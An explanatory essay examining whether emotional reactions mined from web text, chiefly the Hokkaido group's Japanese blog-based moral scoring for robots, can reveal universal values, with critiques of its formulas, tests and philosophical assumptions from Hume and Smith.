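# Whether emotional reactions online reflect universal human values or the values of particular communities

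## The claim and the ideas it depends on

An emotional reaction online is a feeling about an act or event, such as pleasure, anger, shame or disgust, that someone expresses in words, with emoji or with a reaction button. Since the 2000s, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have collected these reactions in bulk and used them to estimate what people consider right and wrong. Some have proposed using the combined reactions as a moral guide for people or machines. Whether they could guide everyone depends on whether they reflect values that humans share or only those of the groups, sites and cultures that produced the text.

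Research on morality in NLP has grown quickly. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on the subject, most of them published after 2018. Of these papers, 32 used data from Twitter and nine used data from Reddit.

### The claim in its strongest form

The boldest case comes from Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, computer scientists at Hokkaido University in Japan, who built a program that scores acts as moral or immoral from the emotion words near them in Japanese web text. Rzepka and Araki (2005), in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, asked whether it would be safer to have "machines imitating millions not few". They reasoned that people learn to speak without learning grammar, and most behave ethically without learning ethics, so a robot might also behave ethically by choosing the actions that most people choose. Rzepka and Araki (2014), in *Experience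 of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*, went further and suggested that machines could become "better and more universal judges than humans", because a program can consult millions of people's experiences and does not tend to skip the inconvenient ones. They held that most people judge others correctly, even when the reasons they give are wrong.

For this to work, people have to react alike, at least in clear cases, and there is some evidence that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), in its June 2026 revision, reports the claim that basic prohibitions on lying, stealing and killing exist in many otherwise very different societies, and that versions of the Golden Rule appear in Confucian and Buddhist texts as well as Western ones.

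The claim also requires feelings to carry information about values, and some theory supports this. The psychologist Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, describes values as beliefs inextricably linked to feeling. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, defines values in terms of feeling. On his account, the brain learns which situations have brought rewards, groups them into concepts, and gives each concept a pleasant or unpleasant emotional tone. These emotionally toned concepts, he says, are the person's values. If he is right, a large enough record of what people like and dislike would roughly show what they value. However, Sotala calls parts of his account a preliminary conjecture and accepts that culture and peer groups shape these feelings.

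Finally, the claim depends on errors cancelling out. Rzepka and Araki give the example of "killing time", which a crude program will count as violence. They argue that such errors matter less and less over millions of sentences. The same hope applies to errors made by the people who write the sentences, and it has a mathematical form that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose n people, an odd number, vote between two answers, one of which is correct, and each person is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then the sum, for every k from (n+1)/2 to n, of C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With p = 0.6, the majority in a group of 101 people is right about 98% of the time, and this probability approaches 1 as n grows.

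In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann explain why real crowds don't become infallible as they grow. The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists, that each voter is more likely than not to find it, and that the votes are independent. Anything that influences many votes at once threatens independence, and misleading evidence is the worst case because it pushes everyone toward the wrong answer. Suppose that in 80% of cases the evidence is good and each person is right with probability 0.7, while in the other 20% it misleads and the probability drops to 0.3. A single person is then right 62% of the time. Larger crowds do better, but their accuracy levels off at 80%, because a very large crowd is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost never right when it misleads.

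In 2014 Rzepka and Araki wrote that it is difficult to say whether the average opinion of Japanese bloggers represents Japanese society, and that crowds are sometimes no wiser than individuals. They also wrote that they did not yet know whether a multilingual version of their system could reach a universal morality.

### Reaction, judgment and value

The claim mixes together emotional reactions, moral judgments and values, which an example can separate. Someone posts a photograph of a dog panting in a parked car on a hot afternoon. One reader reacts emotionally, writing "this makes me sick" and adding an angry face. Another writes that the owner did wrong and deserves a fine, which is a moral judgment, a verdict that an act or person is right, wrong, good or bad. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, offer a rule of thumb for telling moral judgments from matters of taste.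 A moral judgment nearly always comes with the belief that somebody should be rewarded or punished, even if only through praise or gossip. Both comments may rest on a value, a lasting standard by which a person ranks what matters, such as the welfare of animals.

All three often occur together, so a count of one can look like a count of the others, but they can also occur separately. A reader may learn that the engine was running and the air conditioning was on, decide that the owner did nothing wrong, and stay angry anyway. Philosophers call such feelings recalcitrant emotions. *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions* (Grzankowski) gives the example of a person who wakes from a vivid dream angry with her partner while judging that the partner did nothing wrong. It also seems possible to make a moral judgment without much emotion, as when a moderator who has seen a hundred hot-car posts judges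 the next owner at fault and feels little. Sentimentalists, who hold that a sincere moral judgment requires an emotion, would dispute that. McAuliffe's (2018) review of the research found that emotions and moral judgments often occur together, but found little evidence that emotions directly cause or constitute the judgments.

How much a count of emotional reactions can show about moral judgments depends partly on whether the emotion or the judgment comes first. Avramova and Inbar sort the evidence by three claims, from weakest to strongest. There is ample evidence that emotions follow from moral judgments, some that they amplify judgments people would make anyway, and very little that they can make people see a morally neutral act as wrong. Even amplification alone makes it harder to infer the strength of a condemnation from the strength of its words. In one experiment they describe, participants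 watched a video of a man beating a teenager and then judged unrelated cases of careless harm. Those who had heard that the attacker escaped punishment carried their anger over and recommended harsher punishments in the unrelated cases. A commenter who comes to the dog photograph straight from another outrage may well judge it more harshly too.

Values are even harder to infer from the text. Schwartz notes that values go beyond particular actions and situations, that people rarely notice them in everyday decisions, and that each person ranks them. Someone who cares deeply about animals may scroll past the photograph without reacting, while someone who cares little about them may post a furious comment because he dislikes the owner. Two people may also write the same angry comment even though one would smash the window to free the dog and the other puts property first. A person's ranking shows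 only when values conflict, and a comment on a single photograph seldom reveals such a conflict.

Software can find a value word in a post without determining whether the writer endorses the value. The word *loyalty*, for example, can be used to praise or to mock. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) criticises earlier work for ignoring this difference. It also cites a study by Havaldar and colleagues, who looked for value words in tweets of known location and found that the results did not correlate with survey data. That is one study with one method, but it is a reason not to treat a word count as a survey of values. Loose terminology in the research makes the problem harder to see. Of the 92 papers in the survey by Vida and colleagues, 61 did not define their moral terms, and some used "morality" and "value" as synonyms.

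### Three meanings of "universal"

Saying that a value is universal can mean at least three things. The value may be universally shared, meaning that people in nearly all societies have it. It may be universally valid, meaning that it binds everyone, whatever they feel. Or it may be universal on reflection, meaning that people everywhere would agree on it if they were informed and thought it through.

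Each meaning of "universal" calls for different evidence. Surveys and fieldwork can show that people share a value, but whether the value is valid is a matter for moral argument. Observation can only indirectly support a claim about what people would agree on after reflection, because the conditions it assumes mostly don't exist. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen comes close to this last meaning in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999). He points out that if a universal value needed everyone's consent, there might be none, since he knows of no value, not even motherhood, to which nobody has ever objected. In his view, the claim that a value is universal requires that "people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable". Gandhi, for example, argued for non-violence as a universal value without claiming that people everywhere already practised it.

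A reaction can therefore be common to everyone and still be mistaken. Everyone who sees the dog may be furious with its owner, who in fact left the cooling on. That is an error of fact, but moral errors can spread widely too. The moral standards accepted in the United States before the Civil War permitted slavery, and most people now regard its abolition as progress. That view is hard to make sense of if the majority was right simply because it was the majority. Conversely, a valid judgment can be rare, as opposition to slavery was in some places at the time. Anyone tallying published opinion then would have dismissed that opposition as noise and missed the views of most enslaved people altogether.

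A finding that online reactions differ by country would not refute a universal morality, just as a finding that they match would not establish one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that even deep and widespread moral disagreement between societies would not by itself show that moral truth is relative to a society. One side might be misinformed or prejudiced. Agreement may still be some evidence for a universal morality. Objectivists, who hold that moral judgments are true or false for everyone, can say that people agree on certain points because they have been reasonable and well informed about them. But a comment typed within seconds of seeing a photograph is weak evidence of reasonable, well-informed thought.

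### The chain from a feeling to a verdict

The argument takes six steps to get from the dog in the car to a moral judgment for humanity, and any of them can go wrong.

1. People feel something about an act. They may not all feel the same, and much of the psychological evidence on what people feel comes from populations that researchers call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. A recurring complaint is that studies lean too heavily on American undergraduates.

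2. Some of them post it. The furious write and the mildly annoyed move on, while people without internet access never had the choice. The resulting error is selection bias: those whose reactions enter the record differ from those whose reactions do not. What people post also depends on community norms, the standards of conduct that members of one online group expect of each other. A dog-rescue forum may expect outrage at the photograph, and a forum for dark jokes may punish it.

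3. The platform spreads the post or buries it. A ranking system that favours heated posts will make heat look normal. When a site's design, ranking or moderation encourages some pattern of expression across all its groups, that pattern is a platform norm, and a researcher can easily mistake it for a fact about human nature.

4. Software reads an emotion from the text. The usual tool is an emotion lexicon, a list of words and phrases with an emotion assigned to each, and it can misread sarcasm, miss context, or register anger without registering whom the anger is for. Some commenters under the photograph are angry with the owner, others with the person who stopped to take a picture.

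5. Someone combines the readings. This is aggregation, and the method can decide the result. Say 900 posts from one community rate an act at −3 and 100 posts from another rate it at +5. The average post stands at −2.2, so the act comes out as wrong. Give each community equal weight instead, and the average is +1. Neither figure is a miscalculation. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that designers of AI systems often make such choices implicitly.

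6. Someone takes the result as a moral verdict for everyone. This step goes from what certain people felt to what all people ought to do, and no quantity of data covers the distance without a moral premise. Vida and colleagues found papers that set out to describe people's moral views and ended up with models that issue verdicts on new situations.

Gathering more posts mainly helps average out random misreadings at the fourth step. It doesn't capture the reactions of people who never post, and if the platform favours anger, a larger sample from it will give a more precise estimate with the same bias.

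Anyone who uses such a total as a moral guide adopts the values of the people included in it. James Grimmelmann, a professor at Cornell Law School, told The Outline that training an AI on the public's answers to moral dilemmas makes it ethical or unethical in the way that large numbers of people are. It therefore matters which people are included. Only 33 of the papers that Vida and colleagues surveyed named the language they worked with, and for three quarters of those it was English. Rzepka and Araki worked from Japanese pages because they had found that common sense depends on culture, and in 2005 they wanted a household robot that would act as most people "of given culture" do. Such a robot might suit homes in Japan, but its makers would need a further argument before they sold it elsewhere as a judge of right and wrong.

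## How emotional reactions on the web have been turned into moral scores

The Hokkaido program grew out of an attempt to give a chatbot a personality. Rzepka and Araki wanted to compute the average traits of Japanese internet users and give them to a character named "Mr. Internet", who would wear jeans and like beer because most users did. This was much harder than they expected, and by 2005 they were applying the same statistics to other problems, including a safety valve for household robots. A robot alone in a flat with a small child, or with an intruder, has to decide what to do without asking its owner. They proposed that it look up how people on the web feel about the consequences of each action.

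They preferred this to writing rules. Asimov's laws of robotics sound logical, they said, but a robot that must not "harm" anyone first has to know what harms whom in which situation. They also suspected that a machine imitating millions of people would be safer than one following rules written by a few. They thought the web offered some protection because most of it is about ordinary things. They found about 40.9 times more information there on what to do after cutting a finger than on what to do after coming to rule the world, so a program could set a threshold and ignore unusual options.

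The approach needs some large assumptions about people, which the group stated openly. Following the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, they assumed that people do everything in order to feel good. They also assumed that the majority is correct, which they admitted was an imperfect hypothesis and kept for as long as it worked. Their example of a majority error was the height of Mount Everest, which few people know exactly, and they considered such mistakes harmless because everyday life goes on regardless. The example is convenient, because a majority that is wrong about how to treat children or servants does affect everyday life, and a household robot that copied it would repeat the mistreatment.

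Later papers restated the assumption. In *Bacteria Lingualis in The Knowledge Soup*, Rzepka, Komuda and Araki (2009) presumed that most people follow the Golden Rule and that web text, sorted by emotion, would lead to correct ethical reasoning. In 2014, Rzepka and Araki put the assumption differently, saying that most people judge others correctly. This is easier to believe than that most people behave well, since a blogger who cheats on her taxes may still condemn others for cheating. But the group's tests can't confirm it, because they use people's opinions as the right answers.

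### The 2005 formula

The basic score in the 2005 version has the name Positiveness. For any phrase, the program counts how often Japanese web text pairs it with words for liking, loving, disliking and hating. With C standing for a count, Rzepka and Araki printed the formula as follows:

Positiveness = (C(disliked) + 1.3 × C(hated)) / (C(liked) + 1.3 × C(loved))

Strong feelings carry a weight of 1.3, so ten expressions of hatred count as much as thirteen of dislike. The paper gives no derivation for this number.

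Their example was beer, which most Japanese people like, especially cold, although negative opinions dominate for "warm beer". Invented counts show how the formula works. If the program finds "cold beer" with *disliked* 40 times, *hated* 10 times, *liked* 200 times and *loved* 100 times, the top of the fraction is 40 + 13 = 53, the bottom is 200 + 130 = 330, and the score is 0.16. If the counts for "warm beer" are 120, 50, 30 and 10, in the same order, the score is 185 / 43, or 4.3.

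As printed, the ratio rises with dislike, so the drink that people prefer gets the lower Positiveness. But in the paper's text, low Positiveness is a bad sign that should prompt the robot to act. The fraction is probably upside down. Inverting it gives cold beer 6.2 and warm beer 0.23, which fits the text.

The ratio of likes to dislikes ignores sample size. Four dislikes for every like give the same score whether they come from five posts or five thousand. The ratio also treats taste and morality alike, since the same score was meant to cover beer, stealing and killing. A person who hates warm beer doesn't usually think anyone deserves punishment for it, but the formula doesn't distinguish this from the hatred people feel for a thief.

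Rzepka and Araki recognized that context would matter. They noted that sweets are a pleasure for most people but can be a nightmare for a mother worried about her small child's teeth. "Escaping" is neutral by itself but negative during a robbery. They planned to collect such exceptions from the web too.

### From "stealing money" to a ranking of emotions

A fuller algorithm appeared five years later. Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2010), in *Machine Moral Development*, set out to estimate conscience from the emotions that web text associates with an act. They worked through the example of stealing money:

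1. The program takes the phrase *okane wo nusumu*, "stealing money", and a standard Japanese parser splits it into words.
2. It adds verb endings that work roughly like "because", "since" or "if" in English. This produces five phrases that all mean something like "because of stealing money", and the words that follow such a phrase are likely to describe what came of the theft.
3. It sends each phrase to the search engine Yahoo! Japan and collects up to 500 snippets of text for each.
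4. It searches the snippets for the 2,100 items of an emotion lexicon and, separately, for 134 expressions that name social consequences.
5. It ranks the emotions and the consequences by how often they turn up.

The emotion lexicon came from a dictionary by Akira Nakamura, who spent decades collecting emotional expressions from Japanese literature. Its ten classes are joy, anger, gloom, fear, shame, fondness, dislike, excitement, relief and surprise. The entries include single words, such as *ureshii* (happy), and idioms, such as one for joy that translates as "one's heart is dancing". Dislike has 532 entries and shame only 65, so the program may detect people's dislike of an act more easily than their shame about it.

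The list of consequences was inspired by Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who described moral development as a series of stages. In the earliest stage, a child judges how wrong an act is by how severely adults punish it. The list accordingly pairs praise with reprimand, award with penalty, approval with disapproval, legal with illegal, and forgivable with unforgivable. Komuda and colleagues acknowledged that this approach is flawed, because assassins get paid and accidental victims suffer without having done wrong. The list is also difficult to use for a universal score, because the use of words such as "arrested" and "illegal" depends on what a particular country punishes, and some countries punish dissent.

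For stealing money, the program found nine emotion words, including anger three times, sadness twice and fear once. (The worked example's final ranking swaps anger and sadness, but the paper's appendix lists them in this order.) The consequences it found were punishment and scolding. The answer looks sensible, but it is based on nine words from a search that could return up to 2,500 snippets.

Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) gave a rule for turning the ranking into a moral verdict. If the top category holds more than half of the hits, it alone determines the result. Otherwise the top two determine it together, provided they hold more than half between them. The act is "good" if two thirds of the result is positive, "bad" if two thirds is negative, and "ambiguous" otherwise. A search with fewer than three hits is treated as having found nothing.

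The rule gives "bad" for the 2010 emotion counts for stealing money, because anger and sadness, both negative, make up five of the nine hits. It does less well on some of the other phrases that Komuda and colleagues ran that year.

| Phrase | Leading emotions | Leading consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers bloom | joy 56 of 87 | reward |
| Killing a criminal | joy 8, excitement 8, fear 7 of 39 | punishment |
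| Telling a lie | joy 12, dislike 11, sadness 10 of 61 | punishment |
| Deceiving somebody | joy 12, fear 10 of 37 | forgiven |
| Being deceived | joy 25, sadness 17 of 61 | reprimand |
| Having sex | joy 17, liking 16 of 41 | punishment |

When applied to emotions alone, the 2013 rule classifies deceiving somebody as "ambiguous" and the blooming of flowers as morally "good". The counts also don't show whose feelings they are. Joy associated with deception might be felt by the deceiver, a relieved victim or someone describing a surprise party. Komuda and colleagues proposed considering every act from the viewpoints of the doer, the person affected and the onlooker. For "to fire somebody", the most common emotions were fear, joy, excitement and relief, in nearly equal numbers, while for "to be fired" the most common was sadness.

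The results for killing were also partly sensible and partly noisy. For "someone has killed a man", the program found 97 emotional expressions, most often fear (32), followed by excitement (16) and sadness (15). For "has killed mother", dislike, anger and shock together made up 59% of the hits. But "killing 3 people" produced only five hits, including two of anger and one of joy. Komuda and colleagues suspected that the joy came from something like a video game review, since shooting more enemies is better in a game.

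If the explanation about game reviews is right, a larger search would not have helped much, because such errors aren't random. If a fifth of everything people write about killing three people concerns games, joy will appear at about the same rate in five million sentences as in five.

### Tests against human raters

The group first looked for a human baseline in 2010 by asking men aged 20 to 35 to score twelve situations from −5 to +5. The situations included stealing a car and killing a man by accident. The respondents agreed completely on only about 11% of the answers. Komuda and colleagues called this promising but left the situations out of their experiment with the program, partly because so few had produced full agreement.

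Two years later, *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment* (Rzepka and Araki, 2012) made a proper comparison. It used a list of acts from applied ethics textbooks and milder counterparts, such as "killing a cow" and "eating a cow". Seven Japanese raters, six men and one woman aged 22 to 29, scored each act from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical). An average below −2.5 counted as bad, above +2.5 as good, and anything in between as ambiguous. The raters could also mark an act as dependent on context.

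The program's accuracy depended heavily on its settings. With Yahoo! Japan as the source, 55.1% of its verdicts matched the raters' judgments. With a collection of Japanese blogs as the source, agreement was 40.7% using the full lexicon of 1,677 emotion expressions and 77% using only the 145 most frequent. The bloggers and raters were the same in both blog tests, so the 36-point difference came from which expressions the researchers kept. They also compared the settings on a single list of acts, and the best score from such a comparison tends to overstate how well the program would do on other acts.

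In a 2014 summary of the work, Rzepka and Araki reported 77.8% agreement from their 2012 tests. They described a cautious version of majority rule, in which the program adopts the crowd's judgment when more than two thirds agree and avoids the action when opinion is more evenly split, so a dissenting group smaller than a third has no effect on the verdict. Rzepka and Araki blamed most of the failures on a lack of context.

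The 77.8% figure leaves out the acts on which the program gave no verdict. Searching blogs instead of the whole web had sharply reduced the number of phrases it could find, and a program that skips hard cases can have a high rate of agreement on the rest. The f-score, a stricter measure that runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of verdicts that are right with the share of cases covered. The 2012 blog system scored 0.467.

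Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, tried to read emotional reactions less crudely. They again used the blog collection, a 5.5-billion-word snapshot of the Ameba service. Ptaszynski, Rzepka and colleagues (2012) had labelled it for emotion in *Automatically Annotating A Five-Billion-Word Corpus of Japanese Blogs*. The new version turned each verb into 15 conditional forms instead of five. It counted an emotion word only if it came after the act, so that "he was unhappy for a long time, but after he married a nice girl his life changed" would no longer count against marriage. It also skipped negated words and repeated sentences. Because Japanese bloggers often end sentences with emoticons, it replaced these with full stops, which removed one of the clearest signs of feeling in the text.

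They tested this version on 68 of the acts, using the same seven students' ratings. The f-score fell from 0.467 to 0.445, but there were also fewer contradictions, in which the program rated an act good and the students rated it bad, or the reverse. These fell from six to two. For a machine that gives moral advice, avoiding such errors probably matters more than a small loss of coverage, but the difference here was only four acts. A threshold looser than two-thirds, which called an act good when more than 60% of the hits were positive and bad when fewer than 40% were, gave slightly better precision.

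### Pets, wars and video games

The new version's results no longer contradicted the students' judgments on any of the six acts that had caused trouble before, but they did on two others, including "preventing conception". The program matched the words correctly, but most of the bloggers who described the consequences were writing about their pets' reactions, while the students had presumably been thinking of people.

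The other was "preventing a war", an act that hardly anyone condemns. The program had found few examples, and in one of them a blogger argued that preventing wars takes more than telling children that war is a misery and a tragedy. The program counted the words for misery and tragedy as two bad consequences of preventing war, which was enough to make it rate the act as bad. The error also arose partly because *tame*, one of the Japanese forms in the search, can introduce a purpose as well as a cause. The blogger opposed war as much as the students did, but the program counted the sentence as evidence against preventing it.

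Rzepka and Araki acknowledged that irony, negation and complicated expressions cause many mistakes of this kind. They were less worried about fiction. They argued that although the web may be full of invented worlds and games in which killing is the goal, people put their real emotions into those worlds and write there about punishments for evil deeds. This is partly right, since a reader who cheers when a murderer in a novel goes to prison reveals a view about murder. But a player who enjoys shooting three enemies reveals almost nothing about it, and a program that counts joy near the word "killing" cannot tell the two apart.

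Better software can fix part of the problem. In *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, a guide to methods for studying health information online, Cruvinel, Jorge and Lotto (2026) describe newer tools that interpret a word in the context of its sentence instead of looking it up in a list. Such a tool should handle "killing time" correctly, and perhaps the sentence about preventing wars. But they warn that irony, humour, sarcasm and even emoji change meaning between languages and online communities, so researchers should check a tool on the language and population they study.

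Cruvinel and colleagues also warn that people exaggerate feelings online, hide them or put them on for a purpose. They therefore advise treating a sentiment score as a measure of the tone of a published text, not as a direct measure of what its author believes, intends or will do. More accurate software would not solve this problem, because even a program that correctly identified the tone of every angry post about a hot car could not determine how many of the writers were angry.

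### What agreement with seven students can show

If the program had matched the students on every act, it would have shown that Japanese blogs can predict the moral opinions of some young Japanese people, a real achievement for such simple software. But it would have provided very little evidence about people elsewhere, because the bloggers and the raters came from the same country. The students would have agreed with the blogs whether the blogs reflected universal values or purely Japanese ones.

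The panel is also too small to support strong conclusions about Japan. If 65% of a population condemned some act, seven people chosen at random would all condemn it about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.049). If 80% condemned it, all seven would do so about one time in five. So all seven could agree even if a sizeable minority of the population disagreed. The seven were students in their twenties, all but one of them men, rather than a random sample.

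The students sharply disagreed on only two acts, taking revenge and going to a love hotel, which rents rooms to couples by the hour. Their ratings of the other acts don't necessarily show near-universal agreement, because some raters were already allowing for other cultures. One reason for marking "eating a pig" as ambiguous was that some people consider it unethical. Some raters judged "driving a car" to be moral because it gets people to work, while others imagined an accident and rated it lower. Raters can also give similar scores for different reasons. Rzepka and Araki concluded that short phrases are hard to judge and that brief stories might work better.

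A test of universality would need a different design. Researchers could compare the scores from Japanese blogs with the judgments of people in, say, Egypt, Brazil and Sweden. The test would have to include acts on which societies are known to differ, such as eating pork, drinking alcohol, disobeying a parent or having an abortion, because people almost everywhere would agree about murder and theft. If the Japanese scores predicted foreign judgments of the disputed acts as well as they predicted Japanese ones, that would be evidence of shared values. If they predicted the foreign judgments less well, the acts they got wrong would show roughly where values stop being shared.

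The group itself had doubts about how widely its results apply. In 2013, Komuda and colleagues asked whether people could agree on what is good when even neighbours have partly different values. They answered that one could probably extract "do not kill" from every major religion and philosophical system, though the reasons would differ. In 2014, Rzepka and Araki asked whether bloggers represent Japanese society, and noted in the bloggers' favour that most are anonymous and seem to speak openly. They also recognised that groups can judge the same person in opposite ways, as with Osama bin Laden, whom some saw as a hero and others as a criminal who deserved the severest punishment.

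They proposed running the system in several languages and combining the results as a further safeguard. This is sensible, because agreement between blogs in Japanese, Arabic and Portuguese would be much better evidence of universal values than agreement between Japanese blogs and Japanese students, but it would be hard to do. The search method depends on Japanese verb endings, and the group chose Nakamura's ten emotions because they suited a study of one culture, so each new language would need its own equivalents. A single language can also span many cultures, as Spanish does across some twenty countries. If the results differed between languages, someone would have to decide which to accept.

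A second remedy was to check the crowd's reactions against trusted sources, such as highly cited research papers and, in the 2015 version, the law. This might catch conspiracy theories and other factual errors. But it lets a small number of scientists and legislators overrule the crowd, when the method's appeal was that it imitated millions of people. Laws also differ between countries, so using them can't easily turn a Japanese result into a universal one.

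### Pleasant words and right acts

A more basic assumption underlies the errors of reading, which is that the pleasantness of the words around an act indicates whether the act is right. Psychologists call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a word or feeling its valence. Researchers have since measured how closely valence and moral meaning are related in English.

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, built a model that places words in a mathematical space according to the words that appear near them in books. A word counts as morally positive if it lies nearer to a set of virtue words than to a set of vice words. As a check, they compared the model's scores with people's ratings of how pleasant each word is. The correlation was 0.43 over 12,293 words from one collection of texts and 0.38 over 7,141 words from another, so pleasantness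 accounts for about 18% and 14% of the variation in the moral scores. Xie and colleagues expected a loose link, since a word like *dessert* is pleasant without being moral. Because the moral scores came from the model rather than from people, the correlation mainly shows that pleasant words and virtue words appear in similar contexts.

The same model shows that such scores change over time. In English books of the early 1800s, *slavery* lay near the border between virtue and vice, and over the next two centuries it moved toward the centre of vice. A program trained on texts printed in 1810 would have rated slavery less harshly than one trained on texts from 1990, even though slavery was just as cruel in 1810.

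Another method uses word-association experiments, in which people see a word such as *cigarette* and reply with the first words that come to mind. Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral association graph*, scored each word by the share of replies that belong to a list of moral words. If 20 of 100 replies to *cigarette* were words like *bad* or *disgusting*, the score would be 0.2. They then replaced the moral words with a list of emotion words and compared the two versions on text that people had labelled by whether it concerned a moral matter.

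Moral words correlated more strongly with the readers' labels than emotion words did on every type of text: 0.475 against 0.256 on Reddit posts, 0.276 against 0.105 on tweets, and 0.244 against 0.067 on short statements of social rules. The moral list was longer, with 1,705 words against 626, which may explain some of the gap. Emotion words gave a fairly weak signal even though the task was easier than the Hokkaido program's, since it involved only detecting whether a text touches on morality, not deciding which side is right.

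The Hokkaido results don't fully agree with this. In 2012 the trimmed emotion lexicon scored 77%, against 70.3% for the list of social consequences. However, that list covered punishments and rewards more than right and wrong, so it isn't the same comparison. Ramezani and Xu also found a problem relevant to the plan to add languages. They tested their method in English, Dutch and the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay, and it did worst in Spanish. The Dutch and Spanish word lists were machine-translated, and they suspected the translation, which doesn't distinguish that dialect from other kinds of Spanish.

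The Hokkaido group encountered the difference between pleasant and good in their own work. In *Praiseworthy Act Recognition Using Web-based Knowledge and Semantic Categories*, a 2016 workshop paper, Rzepka, Matsumoto and Araki aimed to teach a companion robot when to give compliments. They noted that "I saw a movie" is positive but hardly calls for praise. One of the lexicons they tried came from a statistical procedure that had given each of 55,102 words a positive or negative score, and it had marked the Japanese word for "mom" as negative. Using this lexicon, the program misjudged "to regret one's sins" and "to grieve one's death". Rzepka and colleagues attributed these mistakes to noise in the word scores. A cleaner lexicon might not have prevented them, though, because remorse and mourning are painful, and even people who approve of them describe them in sad words.

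The program's best version agreed with human judges on 94% of the acts for which it found usable text, which were 50 of the 64 tested. That is far above 77.8%, but the task had become easier because three judges had themselves supplied the acts as clear examples of conduct worth praising or not, such as helping someone or breaking a promise. When the judges had earlier rated 119 computer-generated acts, they reached a clear majority on only 54.

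### What became of the approach

Rzepka and Araki described the blog method at greater length in a 2015 book chapter, *Semantic Analysis of Bloggers Experiences as a Knowledge Source of Average Human Morality*. They envisioned moral advisers that could consult the experiences of people in various cultures. The title's reference to "human" morality was aspirational, because the experiments the group published that year used only Japanese blogs. In 2016, Rzepka and colleagues were still only planning surveys, which they called "possibly intercultural".

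In *What People Say?*, Rzepka and Araki (2017) presented the work at a conference on artificial general intelligence and called it web-based casuistry. Casuistry is the old practice of settling a moral question by comparing it with similar cases instead of deriving the answer from a principle. The label suits the method better than calling it a universal judge, because a casuist can say that one theft resembles another without claiming that everyone would condemn both.

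Rzepka's work has since changed as language models have changed the tools. In January 2026, Takeshita and Rzepka (2026) introduced a Japanese dataset for testing language models' moral understanding. Their reason was that some aspects of morality vary between cultures. For example, greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is acceptable in many Western countries but inappropriate in Japan.

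## Whether a widely shared feeling is evidence of right and wrong

Even a program that correctly identified the emotion in every post would only total up what people felt. Whether that total has any bearing on right and wrong is a philosophical question. Sentimentalism, an old tradition in philosophy, holds that morality depends in some way on emotions or similar attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* distinguishes two claims about the thought that a neighbour did something wrong. Explanatory sentimentalists hold that emotions explain why people have the thought. Judgment sentimentalists hold that the thought itself consists of an emotion or something like one, so it is more like wanting to hit an uncooperative computer than believing that Pluto is a planet.

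Neither claim implies that the most common feeling is the right one. Anyone who uses a total of online reactions as a moral guide must also assume that shared feelings make acts right or wrong, or at least indicate which they are.

### Hume and the common point of view

David Hume made the classic case for trusting shared feelings in *Conclusion*, the ninth section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He starts from how people talk. A man who calls someone his enemy or rival speaks "the language of self-love" and expresses feelings that arise from his own circumstances. If he calls the same person vicious or depraved, he expects everyone who hears him to agree, so he has to leave his "private and particular situation" and judge from a point of view he shares with them.

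Hume thought that morality needs a feeling that everyone has, so that people respond to the same act in the same way. The feeling must also extend to everyone, so that people respond even to the conduct of strangers in distant countries or past ages. Ambition meets neither requirement, since what serves one man's ambition pleases only him, and he is indifferent to most of mankind. Only what Hume called humanity, a concern for the good of others, meets both, which is why a reader can be repelled by a tyrant who died centuries ago.

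The internet might look like the ideal place to find this feeling. People who comment on the photograph of the dog in the hot car live far away, have never met the owner and lose nothing if the dog suffers. Many use the kind of language Hume considered moral, calling the owner cruel rather than an enemy.

But the feeling Hume had in mind may be very weak. He allowed that it might not "move even a hand or finger of our body", as long as it gave people a "cool preference" for what helps mankind over what harms it. A feeling that weak won't lead anyone to type a comment or press a reaction button. He thought the selfish passions were perhaps originally stronger. The 2005 Hokkaido formula gave extra weight to hatred and love, so it favoured a kind of intensity that Hume had no reason to trust.

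Hume thought that conversation strengthens moral feeling, which is one reason to listen to what people say to each other online. But in the same paragraph he noted that crowds can fall into the worst disorders from "the slightest and most frivolous occasions".

Hume's own examples also show how hard it is to identify a feeling common to mankind. He listed celibacy, fasting, silence and solitude among the "monkish virtues" that men of sense everywhere reject. Yet Muslims fast during Ramadan, Buddhist and Catholic monks take vows of celibacy, and many people admire them for it. Hume answered that superstition and false religion had distorted such people's judgment. This may be true of some of them, but anyone can protect a claim of universal agreement by declaring the dissenters prejudiced. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his theory presupposes that people given the same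 information would approve of much the same things. That is a claim about human psychology and could be false.

### Smith's impartial spectator

Hume's friend Adam Smith gave a fuller account of how feelings need correcting. *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) begins by observing that people often feel sorrow at the sorrow of others, but Smith also saw that they feel it unevenly. He imagined an earthquake swallowing all of China. A humane European would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and then sleep soundly, whereas the prospect of losing his little finger would keep him awake. The man still knows that a finger matters less than millions of lives. Smith argued that he knows this because people check their feelings against those of an impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker who understands the situation and has no stake in it.

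Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, explains how Smith's idea of sympathy differs from Hume's. On Hume's account, thinking of another person's pain is itself painful. Smith replied that we can know exactly how upset a man is over a scratched knee without sympathizing with him at all. On Smith's account, we imagine ourselves in the man's position and compare how we would react with how he is reacting. If his reaction is much more extreme, we disapprove of it.

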